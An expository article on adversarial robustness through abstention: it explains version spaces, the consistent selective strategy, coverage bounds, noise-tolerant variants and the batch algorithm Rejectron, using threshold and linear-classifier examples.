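# Adversarial robustness through abstention when hypotheses consistent with the training data disagree

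## The basic idea and the terms it needs

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", to an input. A learning procedure, or learner, builds the classifier from labelled examples, called the training data. These examples rarely determine the label of every later input, and an attacker can search the undetermined inputs for ones the classifier gets wrong. One defence is to abstain, which means returning no label, when rules that fit the training data disagree about the label.

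In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) trace classifiers that can refuse to predict back to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, and they take the idea of keeping every rule that fits the data from Mitchell's 1977 work. Researchers later used the two ideas together against an adversary.

### A threshold on a line

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method with a very simple problem. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rule is a threshold that the learner does not know. Inputs at or above the threshold are positive, and inputs below it are negative.

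Suppose the largest negative training point is 0.20 and the smallest positive one is 0.35. Every threshold above 0.20 and no higher than 0.35 fits the data perfectly, and no other threshold does. So the learner labels everything up to 0.20 negative and everything from 0.35 upward positive, and abstains in between.

An adversary who chooses the inputs can force any number of refusals but no mistakes. If the adversary sends 0.21, 0.28 and 0.34, which all lie in the gap, the learner refuses all three. Outside the gap, the learner's label is correct wherever in the gap the true threshold lies.

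A learner that cannot abstain must pick a threshold, say 0.275. If the true threshold is 0.34, it mislabels the input 0.30, and the adversary can send that input repeatedly. Telling the learner the correct label after each answer does not stop the mistakes, because the adversary can keep choosing new inputs closer to the true threshold. Goel and colleagues point out that the number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

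The standard vocabulary fits this example closely:

- The **hypothesis class** is the set of classifiers among which the learner looks for the true one. Here it contains every threshold between 0 and 1.
- A **consistent hypothesis** is a classifier in the class that labels every training example correctly. The threshold 0.25 is consistent. The threshold 0.40 is not, because it makes the positive example at 0.35 negative.
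- The **version space** is the set of all consistent hypotheses, here the thresholds above 0.20 and up to 0.35.
- The **disagreement region** is the set of inputs to which at least two hypotheses in the version space give different labels, here the inputs strictly between 0.20 and 0.35.

The version space and the disagreement region look almost identical in the example on a line, but this resemblance is specific to the example. A version space is a set of classifiers, while a disagreement region is a set of inputs, and with images the two look nothing alike. The rule of answering exactly where the whole version space agrees is called the consistent selective strategy. Many authors write "rejection" instead of "abstention".

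A learner that can refuse inputs may also refuse ordinary ones. **Coverage** is the share of inputs from the training distribution that the learner labels. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 15% of them fall in the gap, so coverage is 85%. Those 15% are **false abstentions**, refusals of ordinary inputs that no adversary chose or altered. The adversary's thousand refused inputs do not count toward the 15%.

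This way of scoring is common in the theory. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, count every mistake against the learner, but count an abstention only when the input was ordinary. That seems right for a filter that can set aside what it refuses, but less obviously right when a person has to look at each refused input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a commercial detector of phishing webpages that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers identified 100 of 4,600 such cases as adversarial, but the analysts had to deal with all 4,600.

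### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee of no mistakes depends on **realizability**, which means that the true labelling rule is in the hypothesis class. Suppose the true rule is not a threshold but labels inputs positive only between 0.30 and 0.80, and the largest point in a small training sample is 0.75, a positive one. All consistent thresholds then agree on labelling 0.90 positive, although its true label is negative.

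If the class is too small, the hypotheses that fit the data can all make the same error. The learner could reduce this risk by searching a larger class, such as all intervals, but it would then abstain on more inputs. An interval that fits the data may end anywhere from 0.75 upward, so every input above 0.75 joins the disagreement region and coverage drops from 85% to 60%. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) shows the same tradeoff with rectangles in the plane. The data determine the labels of two of three test points when the rectangles must be parallel to the axes, but none when the rectangles may tilt.

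The proofs measure the size of a class by its **VC dimension** d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1, because a single point can receive either label, but no threshold can label the left of two points positive and the right one negative.

An **empirical risk minimizer** (ERM) is a procedure that returns a hypothesis with the fewest errors on given labelled examples. On the threshold data, it returns some threshold in the gap, and the data give no reason to prefer one threshold in the gap over another.

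### Attacks and the usual defences

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a classifier mislabels it. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats a well-known case. An image classifier correctly labelled a picture as a panda with 57% confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after a tiny change to the picture. The same can happen with points on the line. If a classifier's threshold is 0.275 and the true threshold is 0.34, moving an input from 0.26 to 0.29 turns a correct negative into a false positive.

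The **perturbation radius**, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, and it is meaningful only if the distance used to measure the change is stated. For images, the distance may be the largest change to any one pixel value (ℓ∞), the straight-line length of the whole change (ℓ2) or the number of values changed (ℓ0). In the example on the line, a radius of 0.03 is enough.

Some work on abstention sets no radius within which the adversary must stay. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the adversary submit any input. They note that people who evade filters for explicit images often use conspicuous tricks, such as placing a large coloured rectangle over the picture. The threshold learner's guarantee also holds for every input, however far the adversary has moved it.

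A **targeted attack** tries to make a classifier output one chosen wrong label, while an **untargeted attack** succeeds with any wrong label. The two are the same when there are only two labels. With ten labels, any of the nine wrong ones counts as success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack.

A **white-box attacker** knows the model and its parameters, and so can compute which small changes to an input do the most damage. An **adaptive attack** is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. NIST counts adaptive attacks as part of the white-box setting, but white-box attacks in experiments are not always adaptive. An attacker may know every parameter of a network and still run a standard attack that ignores the refusal rule, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. To defeat abstention, an adaptive attacker needs an input that the model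 labels wrongly instead of refusing. No such input exists for the threshold learner, so full knowledge of the method does not help the attacker.

Researchers usually score a defence by its **robust accuracy**, the share of test inputs it still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation radius. Two families of defence are the standard comparisons. One is **adversarial training**, which trains a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples generated during training. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), a paper on computing such examples, describes it as the most robust kind of defence among those without a proof of robustness. Adversarial training also requires more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

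A **certified defence** proves for a given input that no change within a certain radius alters the model's label. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the label the model gives most often. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), its radii are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see.

A certificate of this sort shows that one classifier gives the same label throughout a neighbourhood of inputs, but that label may be wrong. If all the classifiers in the version space agree on the label of a single input, that label is correct when the problem is realizable, but a nearby input may still fall in the disagreement region.

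### Low confidence and undetermined labels

Most systems that refuse inputs do so when confidence is low, meaning that the input lies close to the decision boundary of the single chosen classifier. Abstaining when the training data leave the label undetermined is a different rule, and each rule can refuse inputs that the other accepts.

In this example, the hypothesis class is all straight lines in the plane, with points on one side labeled positive and points on the other labeled negative. The training data are two negative points at (−0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 1) and two positive points at (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 1). The learner chooses the vertical line midway between the two pairs.

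A test input at (0.1, 0.5) is only 0.1 from the chosen boundary, so a rule that refuses anything within 0.5 of the boundary refuses it. But the data determine the input's label, because it lies directly between the two positive examples, and any straight line that puts both examples on the positive side also puts every point between them there.

Another test input, at (1, 10), is ten times as far from the boundary, and the confidence rule labels it positive. Yet a slightly tilted line, through (−0.075, 0) and (0.075, 1), also separates the training points without error. At height 10 that line is at x = 1.425, which puts the input on the negative side. The training data therefore do not determine the input's label. An adversary would look for inputs like this one, because the classifier is confident there without good reason.

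The panda example shows the same weakness in a real network. With a confidence cutoff anywhere between 57% and 99%, the network would have withheld the correct answer and given the wrong one.

Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015) turned the distinction into a measurement that also works on noisy data. The method fits a classifier, fits it again while forcing the opposite label on the test input, and compares the two errors on the training data. If the forced fit is nearly as good, the data hardly constrain that label and the method abstains. In tests on six medical datasets, using linear classifiers trained on 100 examples at a time, it did better than abstaining based on distance from the decision boundary on five datasets and tied on the sixth. On the Pima dataset, the distance rule's error stayed at 8% or higher however often it abstained,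 while the refitting rule's error fell steadily to zero as it abstained more. The experiments included no adversary, so they support the distinction but not any claim about security.

Noise can also cause low confidence. Where two classes overlap, the label of a particular input is uncertain even if the best rule is known perfectly, and more training data will not help. More data can settle a label that is undetermined because the consistent hypotheses disagree. A single probability does not always show which kind of uncertainty is present. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is one half, either because the coin is known to be fair or because its bias is unknown and the probability is an average over all possible biases.

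MIRI gives a more practical example under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". A training set contains only house cats and dogs, so it doesn't determine whether a wild cat counts as a cat. A network trained on it may well still answer with high confidence.

### Three questions for the evidence

When the learner is choosing among thresholds and the problem is realizable, every answer it gives is correct. For a neural network, there may be no proof that the answers are correct, only a count of errors under the attacks that people have tried.

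A learner that refuses every input never errs, so a low error rate means little unless we also know the coverage, the fraction of ordinary inputs the learner answers. The 15% refusal rate in the threshold example may be tolerable, and it shrinks as training points narrow the gap from both sides.

To apply the rule to thresholds, the learner only has to remember two numbers. For straight lines, El-Yaniv and Wiener reduce the decision to two tests. The learner adds the new input to the training data, first as a positive and then as a negative, and checks each time whether some line still separates the classes. If one does in both tests, the learner abstains. These two cases leave open whether anyone can compute the rule for a neural network.

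This rule is hard to apply to neural networks. They are so flexible that many can do equally well on the training distribution and still differ on unusual inputs, according to *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023). A network large enough to memorise its training set can usually memorise one more example with either label, so the exact rule would abstain on nearly every input. Practical versions instead compare a few networks found by ordinary training.

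Agreement among a few hypotheses that fit the training data is weaker evidence than agreement among all of them. For example, five thresholds sampled between 0.26 and 0.30 all label the input 0.33 positive, but the threshold 0.34 fits the data just as well and labels it negative.

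## What agreement among consistent hypotheses proves about a single input

El-Yaniv and Wiener give a short proof that, in the realizable case, every answer from the consistent selective strategy is correct. The learner answers only outside the disagreement region, using the label from any consistent hypothesis f. The true labelling rule h\* labels every training example correctly, so it belongs to the version space, as does f. If the learner answers on an input x, every hypothesis in the version space gives x the same label, so f(x) = h\*(x).

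The argument holds whether x is an ordinary input, a slightly altered picture, or something an attacker built from scratch after reading the learner's code and training data. The training inputs need not be a random sample either, as long as their labels are correct. An attacker who picks the training inputs but cannot falsify their labels can make the learner abstain more often but cannot make it give a wrong answer.

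Only coverage, meaning how often the learner answers, requires a probabilistic assumption. Predicting it requires assuming that the training examples and test inputs come from the same distribution, which is false of inputs an adversary chooses. The learner can therefore refuse every input an adversary sends without violating any of the coverage bounds below.

### Where the demand for zero errors came from

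In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) wanted a learner that never errs so that they could teach it complicated rules one piece at a time, not so that it could resist attackers. One such rule is the tax rule for who counts as a dependent. A teacher first gives labelled examples of a simple piece, like "my child or my parent", and later gives examples of pieces built from it. An undetected mistake in an early piece would spoil the later lessons, so the learner keeps every formula that fits each piece and uses an example in a later lesson only if the formulas for the earlier pieces agree on it. When the formulas differ on a new case, it answers "I don't know". Rivest and Sloan give the example of an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose relatives in between have all died.

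Rivest and Sloan called a learner reliable if it never gives a wrong answer. A learner that always outputs "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also required that, with high probability, the learner abstains on only a small share of ordinary inputs. The idea has been reinvented or renamed more than once. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) lists "perfect selective classification" and "confident learning" as later names for it, and El-Yaniv and Wiener wrote in 2010 that nobody had considered the zero-error case before.

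The requirement to be useful proved hard to meet. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, proved that no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles in this way. The difficulty arises because, when all the training examples are negative, a tiny rectangle could still enclose any point the learner has not seen. Kivinen also showed that for simple rules of the form "A and B and C", the number of examples needed grows faster than any polynomial in the number of variables. The numbers stay high even when the examples come from a uniform distribution. According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019), researchers had mostly abandoned the model by the early 1990s in favour of ordinary learning, which tolerates a small error rate.

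### How many ordinary inputs the learner can answer

For a finite hypothesis class there is a guarantee that holds for every distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that if the learner has m random training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) · [(ln 2) · min(|H|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)],

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and |X| the number of possible inputs. With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner answers at least 92.8% of ordinary inputs and makes no mistakes on them.

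The proof uses a union bound over groups of hypotheses. If the members of a group all agree on less than a fraction 1 − a of ordinary inputs, the whole group fits the training data only if all m examples fall where its members agree, which has probability at most (1 − a)^m. There are at most 2^|H| groups, so the probability that at least one such group fits the data is at most 2^|H| · (1 − a)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for a gives the bound, with |X| replacing |H| when there are fewer inputs than hypotheses.

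A learner that always answers has a much smaller bound on its error rate than the learner that never errs has on its refusal rate, because the error bound depends on ln |H| and the refusal bound on |H|. In the same example, the first learner makes at most 0.8% errors, while the second refuses up to 7.2% of inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this gap is real with a class in which each hypothesis marks one item as positive and all others as negative. A negative example rules out only the hypothesis for that item, so unseen items stay undetermined. For a suitable distribution, the refusal rate is at least about |H|/(8m), with probability at least δ.

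El-Yaniv and Wiener conclude that any learner certain to make no errors, whatever the distribution and the true rule in the class, has at most the coverage of the consistent selective strategy. To see why, suppose another learner answers on an input where the consistent selective strategy abstains. Two consistent hypotheses disagree on that input, so one of them contradicts the answer. That hypothesis could be the true rule, since it fits the same training data, and then the learner's answer would be wrong.

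A learner can increase its coverage by accepting some errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse a compromise that answers in the disagreement region with probability α, and they bound its error rate for every level of coverage between the two extremes. This is sensible for ordinary inputs but a poor idea against an adversary, because the bound covers average error over the training distribution and an adversary can choose every input from the disagreement region.

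Most classifiers in practical use belong to infinite classes, for which no coverage guarantee holds across all distributions. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this with straight lines in the plane. The ordinary inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, like the curves in ")(", and the true rule is a line that passes between them. When a new point falls between two training points on the right-hand arc, the curvature allows some line to put the new point on the same side as the entire left-hand arc and the right-hand training points on the other. This line and the true one both fit the training data but disagree about the new point, so its label is undetermined. The same is true of practically every other point, so coverage is zero for any finite sample.

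The class in this example is small by the usual measure, with a VC dimension of only 3. By a standard bound, a line that fits 1,000 training examples mislabels at most about 5% of ordinary inputs, with 95% confidence. The zero-error learner must refuse every input, even though an ordinary learner would make few errors on the same problem. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, avoids this limitation by allowing a small share of errors and examining a whole batch of test inputs at once.

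Results are better for kinder distributions. Only a few training points usually matter to the version space, and for thresholds it is just the two on either side of the gap. With linear classifiers, the ones that matter lie on the outer edge of each class. If the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds), there are few such points, since most of a Gaussian sample lies well inside its own outline. For k dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

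coverage ≥ 1 − O( (log m)^(k²) / m · 1/δ^((k+3)/2) ).

They call this a strong indication that the method could be useful in practice. The bound shows that coverage approaches 100% as the sample grows, but the exponent k² makes it useless for predicting coverage in even moderately high dimensions. With k = 10 and natural logarithms, m must reach about 10^281 before (log m)^100 / m drops below 1. Actual coverage may be much higher than the bound.

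It can also be bad even when the distribution is less contrived than the two arcs. Hopkins and colleagues studied linear classifiers on inputs spread evenly through a ball in k dimensions. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed to reduce the share of inputs refused to a grows as (1/a)^((k+1)/2). In nine dimensions, halving the refusal rate takes about 32 times as many examples, whereas halving the error rate of an ordinary learner takes about twice as many. They also found that if the person labelling the data can say which of two inputs lies further toward the positive side, the number of examples grows only about as fast as k/a.

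### Testing an input by fitting both labels

A version space can contain infinitely many hypotheses, so a learner cannot check them one by one. The two-fit test of El-Yaniv and Wiener instead adds the input to the training data with each label in turn and tries to fit each enlarged set. The learner abstains if it can fit both sets, and otherwise predicts the one label that fits.

The threshold learner's training data leave a gap between 0.20 and 0.35. If the input 0.28 is labelled positive, any threshold above 0.20 and up to 0.28 fits. If it is labelled negative, any threshold above 0.28 and up to 0.35 fits. Both labels are consistent with the training data, so the learner abstains. For the input 0.40, a positive label fits every threshold in the version space. A negative label would need a threshold above 0.40, which would mislabel the positive example at 0.35. The learner therefore answers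 "positive", the only label consistent with the training data.

The test is exact for any hypothesis class. A hypothesis that fits an enlarged set also fits the original data, so it belongs to the version space, and it gives the new input the label under test. Both fits therefore succeed exactly when two members of the version space disagree about the input. The time needed for fitting depends on the class. For linear classifiers on noise-free data, El-Yaniv and Wiener cite an algorithm whose running time is at most proportional to m·r³, where r is no more than the number of dimensions plus one.

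The same test can improve other refusal rules. A system that refuses inputs near its decision boundary can run the two fits first and answer whenever the data determine the label. When the problem is realizable, every answer this adds is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that the change improved the usual distance rule for linear classifiers.

A failed fit also explains the answer. The input 0.40 must be positive because of the single training example at 0.35, and the learner could show that example to anyone who doubted the label. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) uses the term "certificate" for a subset of the training data that proves a label in this way, and looks for the smallest certificates.

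### When some training labels are wrong

The proof that the learner makes no errors fails if the training data contain a false label, because the true rule may then no longer be in the version space. One remedy is to assume that at most b training examples are corrupted and keep every hypothesis that errs on at most b training examples. Suppose the threshold learner's next training points outward are a negative at 0.15 and a positive at 0.42. If one label may be false, every threshold above 0.15 and up to 0.42 remains possible, so the learner refuses to answer between 0.15 and 0.42 instead of only between 0.20 and 0.35. Its answers outside this wider region are still correct if the limit holds. Blum and Nguyen (2026), in *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression*, credit this 2022 extension to Balcan and others.

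Blum and Nguyen extend it to learners that predict a number. Their learner returns the set of values that remain possible, assuming the true function cannot change faster than a known rate. In one of their examples, two training points close to the test input have the values 10 and −10, which cannot both be right. If at most one training point is corrupt, the true value must be between 9 and 10 or between −10 and −9. A learner that returned an average near zero would return a value the data rule out.

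*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) deals with hypothesis classes so flexible that they can fit either label on almost any input. For each test input and each limit b on the number of corrupted training examples, the learner returns a label and a complexity level. The label is correct if the attacker stayed within the limit and the true rule is less complex than that level. To rely on the label, a user must still judge how complex the true rule is.

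With ordinary noise, nobody knows how many labels are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), therefore keep all hypotheses whose training error is close to the lowest achievable. Write R̂(h) for the share of training examples that a hypothesis h mislabels, and let ĥ be an empirical risk minimizer, so that R̂(ĥ) is as low as possible. For a test input x, let h̃ₓ be the hypothesis with the lowest training error among those that give x the opposite label from ĥ. The refitting rule for noisy data compares the errors of these two hypotheses, and the difference is the disbelief index of x:

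D(x) = R̂(h̃ₓ) − R̂(ĥ).

Suppose the threshold learner has 100 training examples and 12 of them are positives between 0.35 and 0.50. Forcing the input 0.50 to be negative mislabels all 12, so D(0.50) = 0.12. Forcing either label on 0.28 adds no errors, so D(0.28) = 0. On noise-free data, an index of zero means both labels fit perfectly, and the method reduces to the two-fit test. Predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML) also refits to each label, but it compares probabilities instead of counting errors.

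A lemma in the 2011 paper gives the cutoff below which the learner has to abstain. It abstains exactly when

D(x) ≤ 2σ(m, δ/4, d), where σ(m, δ, d) = 2·√( 2·(d·ln(2em/d) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

Here d is the VC dimension and e is the base of natural logarithms. Since h̃ₓ is the best hypothesis that gives x the other label, if it is not within the cutoff of the lowest error, no other hypothesis that gives x that label is either. The 2011 proof covers one direction of this claim, and Wiener and El-Yaniv proved the other in 2015.

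This guarantee is weaker than the noise-free one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every answer the learner gives matches that of the best hypothesis in the class. This holds for inputs from any source, but the best hypothesis may be wrong on some of them. An adversary who finds such an input gets a wrong label, and nothing causes the learner to abstain. The guarantee also requires the training examples to be a random sample, which the noise-free proof did not.

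Coverage under noise depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, which Steve Hanneke introduced to study how many labels a learner must ask for. Take all hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a share r of ordinary inputs, find the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio takes as r varies. For thresholds it is 2, because such hypotheses can lie on either side of the best one. For lines on the two arcs it is infinite, since a line can cut off any single point while changing almost nothing else. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

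coverage ≥ 1 − B·θ·(4σ(m, δ/4, d))^β.

The constants B and β describe the noise. If a hypothesis has an error rate at most r above that of the best hypothesis, the two disagree on at most a fraction B·r^β of inputs. Even with β = 1, its most favourable value, the bound on refusals shrinks only about as fast as 1/√m, compared with 1/m for finite classes without noise.

The cutoff is also far too strict for small samples. For thresholds with 100 training examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 1.9. A difference between two error rates cannot exceed 1, so the learner would refuse every input. In their experiments, El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped the cutoff and ranked test inputs by the index D(x), refusing those with the lowest values first. Their results therefore test how well the index ranks inputs, but provide little evidence about the guarantee.

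They had to approximate the index as well, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on noisy data is computationally hard. They used support vector machines (SVMs), a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, with a heavy penalty on training errors. To force a label on a test input, they added it to the training data with ten times the weight of all other examples combined. They repeated the calculation on 11 random resamples of the training data and took the median. In these experiments, the index beat the distance rule on five of six medical datasets and tied on the sixth, averaged over 500 repetitions that usually had 200 test examples each.

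The tie was on the Hepatitis dataset, which Wiener and El-Yaniv later noted had only 29 test examples, too few to show a small difference. In their 2015 paper, they also tested a more flexible SVM with a curved boundary, and the index did significantly better on all six datasets. The distance rule contributed to the index's success, because many inputs had the same index and distance was used to rank them.

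A method that needs less computation would sample some of the good hypotheses and accept a label when a strong majority of them predict it. Wiener and El-Yaniv explain that this loses the guarantee because the best hypothesis might differ from all the others on a single input, which the training data will almost certainly miss. Every other hypothesis would then predict the wrong label for that input. This hardly matters for ordinary inputs, since that one almost never comes up, but an adversary could send it.

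### When an attacker has moved an ordinary input

So far, an answer counts as correct if it matches the true label of the input the learner receives. In many attacks, someone alters an ordinary input x into another input z, and the true label of x may matter more than that of z. For example, if a spammer rewrites a message so thoroughly that it is no longer spam, "not spam" is correct for the new message but wrong for the original.

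In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) determine what a learner can guarantee under four such notions of loss. Their learner returns a label and a reliability radius η, and the label is correct if the attacker moved the input by less than η. For each notion, they prove which inputs can have a radius of at least η in a realizable problem, and that no learner with this guarantee can give that radius to any other input.

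| Notion of loss | The attacker succeeds if | The learner can be certain about z if |
|---|---|---|
| True label | the answer differs from the true label of z | all consistent hypotheses agree on z |
| Constrained adversary | the answer differs from the true label of z, and x has the same true label as z | all consistent hypotheses agree on z |
| Stability | the answer differs from the true label of x | all consistent hypotheses give one and the same label to every input closer than η to z |
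| Incentive-aware | the answer differs from the true label of x, and the attacker alters only inputs whose true label is 0 | they agree that z is 0, or they agree that z is 1 and the stability condition holds |

In the threshold example, the learner can be certain that the input 0.40 is positive, however far someone moved it. Under stability loss, it can be certain that the original input was positive only if the attacker moved it by less than 0.05, because an original below 0.35 might have been negative. The incentive-aware case resembles loan applications, where 1 means approval and only applicants who deserve a refusal have a reason to cheat. An application whose true label is still 0 after any changes must have started as a 0, so the learner doesn't need a radius to be certain of its original label.

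Even when the region of certainty is large, an attacker can push an input that the learner would have answered into the disagreement region, where the learner refuses it. Balcan and colleagues bound the share of ordinary inputs that are safe from this, for linear classifiers through the origin and a family of distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. If the attacker can move an input by a straight-line distance of up to ε, the safe share under true-label loss is at least 1 − 2ε, minus a term that shrinks as the training sample grows. With ε = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the bound approaches 80%. Under stability loss, the share that keeps a reliability radius of at least η after the attack is at least 1 − 2(ε + η), minus a similar term. With ε still 0.1 and η = 0.05, this bound approaches 70%.

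The learner computes the radius for a linear classifier by searching for the point closest to z on which two consistent classifiers disagree. Balcan and colleagues write this search as an optimization problem that one can try to solve with general-purpose software. They also propose a looser version that penalizes training errors instead of forbidding them. They leave open how to compute the radius efficiently for neural networks.

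## Proofs for a batch of test inputs chosen by an adversary

The consistent selective strategy never errs, but it may refuse nearly every input. A learner that answers more often will sometimes be wrong, and an adversary who finds one wrong answer can send the same input repeatedly. If the learner fixed in advance which inputs to refuse, this can raise its error rate to 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by showing the learner a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides where to abstain. The learner can then treat a thousand near-copies of one image as suspicious, even if each copy would look ordinary by itself.

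### Why the batch helps

Suppose the hypothesis class contains every interval on a line, with inputs inside the interval positive and all others negative, and all the training examples are negative. The true interval may lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. If the learner decides in advance to answer "negative" in some gap and the true interval is there, the adversary can send only inputs from that interval, and the learner will get them all wrong. If the learner refuses to answer in every gap, it refuses practically every new input.

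Once it has the batch, the learner can pick a number k, abstain on the inputs in every gap that holds more than k test inputs, and answer "negative" on the rest. An interval that contains no training points lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes, whatever inputs the adversary chose.

The learner also refuses a limited share of ordinary inputs. With n training examples and n test inputs, at most n/k gaps can be overfull, and a typical gap holds about 1/n of the training distribution. The learner therefore refuses roughly 1/k of ordinary inputs, ignoring a logarithmic factor. If n is 10,000 and k is 100, the mistake rate and the refusal rate are both about 1%. A smaller k means fewer mistakes but more refusals, and the general theorem has the same tradeoff.

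Some systems must respond before a full batch arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an image filter could classify each image immediately and run the batch check once a day, so that staff can inspect suspicious images and block them later. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) treats the batch setting as the offline counterpart of problems in which the learner must answer each input as it arrives.

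### What PQ learning requires

The name **PQ learning** comes from two distributions, P for the training inputs and Q for the test inputs, which may have nothing in common. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. If f is the true rule, which must be in the hypothesis class, the learner succeeds when

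Pr[x from P is outside S] + Pr[x from Q is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

The algorithm must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class, using data and computing time at most polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The first term is the rate of false abstention. It measures refusals on P, even though the learner will face inputs from Q, because no learner can guarantee few refusals on Q. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 was given no examples of COVID-19, so if Q consists only of COVID scans, it may be right to refuse them all. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the refusal rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

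That bound can be very loose. In one of their examples, the training data cover 100 species of mushroom equally, while the test inputs come equally from ten species, nine of them familiar and one new, so the total variation distance is 0.91. Yet a learner that refuses nothing from P refuses at most the new species, which makes up 10% of the test inputs.

In PQ learning, the adversary must choose Q before seeing h. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a harder game. The learner first trains h, and a batch of test inputs is drawn from P. The adversary sees the training data, the batch, the true rule, h and the learner's code, then replaces as many of the test inputs as it likes with any inputs it likes. Only then does the learner choose S. Because the learner's algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can work out in advance which inputs the learner would refuse for each possible batch.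 The score is the sum of the errors on the altered batch and the refusals on the original one.

### Rejectron step by step

The algorithm, Rejectron, searches for hypotheses that fit the training data as well as h does but disagree with h on many inputs in the batch.

1. Fit a first hypothesis h to the training data with an ERM. In a realizable problem, h makes no training errors.
2. Among hypotheses that agree with h on every training example, find the rival c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
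3. If c disputes more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which c and h differ, including future ones, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label everything that remains.

Step 2 maximizes a score over the whole hypothesis class:

score(c) = (share of the batch not yet refused on which c and h differ) − Λ · (share of the training inputs on which c and h differ).

The weight Λ is n + 1, so a single disagreement with h on the training data lowers a rival hypothesis's score by (n + 1)/n. This is more than the rival could gain by disagreeing with h on the entire test batch. Since h itself scores zero, the highest-scoring hypothesis always fits the training data perfectly.

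The learner can find the hypothesis with the highest score in one call to an ERM. It builds an artificial dataset in which each training example appears Λ times with its usual label, and each remaining test input appears once with the opposite of the label h gives it. A hypothesis with the fewest errors on this dataset has the highest score. The two-fit test is similar, but it flips the label of one input at a time rather than the whole batch. With 10,000 training examples, the artificial dataset has about 100 million entries, although an ERM that accepts weighted examples needs only 20,000. The learner refuses more than a fraction ε of the batch in each round, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

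In the earlier threshold example, where the training data leave a gap between 0.20 and 0.35, suppose h is the threshold 0.275. The batch has 700 ordinary inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus 300 copies of 0.30 from an adversary, and ε is 10%. The threshold 0.35 disagrees with h on every input from 0.275 up to 0.35, which includes all 300 copies and about 52 ordinary inputs. That is 35% of the batch, which is more than ε, so Rejectron refuses this range. On the remaining inputs, the consistent threshold that disagrees most with h is just above 0.20. It disagrees on about 52 inputs, or 5% of the batch, which is less than ε, so Rejectron stops and answers "negative" between 0.20 and 0.275. It may be wrong about those 52 inputs, but it refuses only 7.5% of ordinary inputs, half as many as the consistent selective strategy.

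### Why both rates stay low

When Rejectron stops, the share of the batch that h answers and mislabels is always at most ε, for any batch. Suppose the share were above ε. The true rule f agrees with h on all the training data and, among the answered inputs, disagrees with it on exactly the mislabeled ones. So f would have scored above ε as a rival, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

The proof about refusals assumes that the training inputs and the original test inputs come from the same distribution. Rejectron never refuses a training input, because every rival agrees with h on all of them. To refuse many of the original test inputs, it would need a refusal region that contains none of the n training inputs but many of n others drawn from the same distribution.

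For any one region this is very unlikely. Pool the 2n inputs and split them at random into a training half and a test half. If the region contains s of them, the chance that all s land in the test half is at most 2^(−s). With T rivals, the regions Rejectron could produce divide the 2n inputs in at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) different ways, where d is the VC dimension. Adding up the small probabilities over all of these shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of original test inputs refused is at most

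(1/n) · [(2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)].

This covers every possible choice of rivals, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing a batch that steers Rejectron toward particular rivals. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the adversary can also add correctly labelled training examples without weakening the bounds, provided Λ still exceeds the number of training examples.

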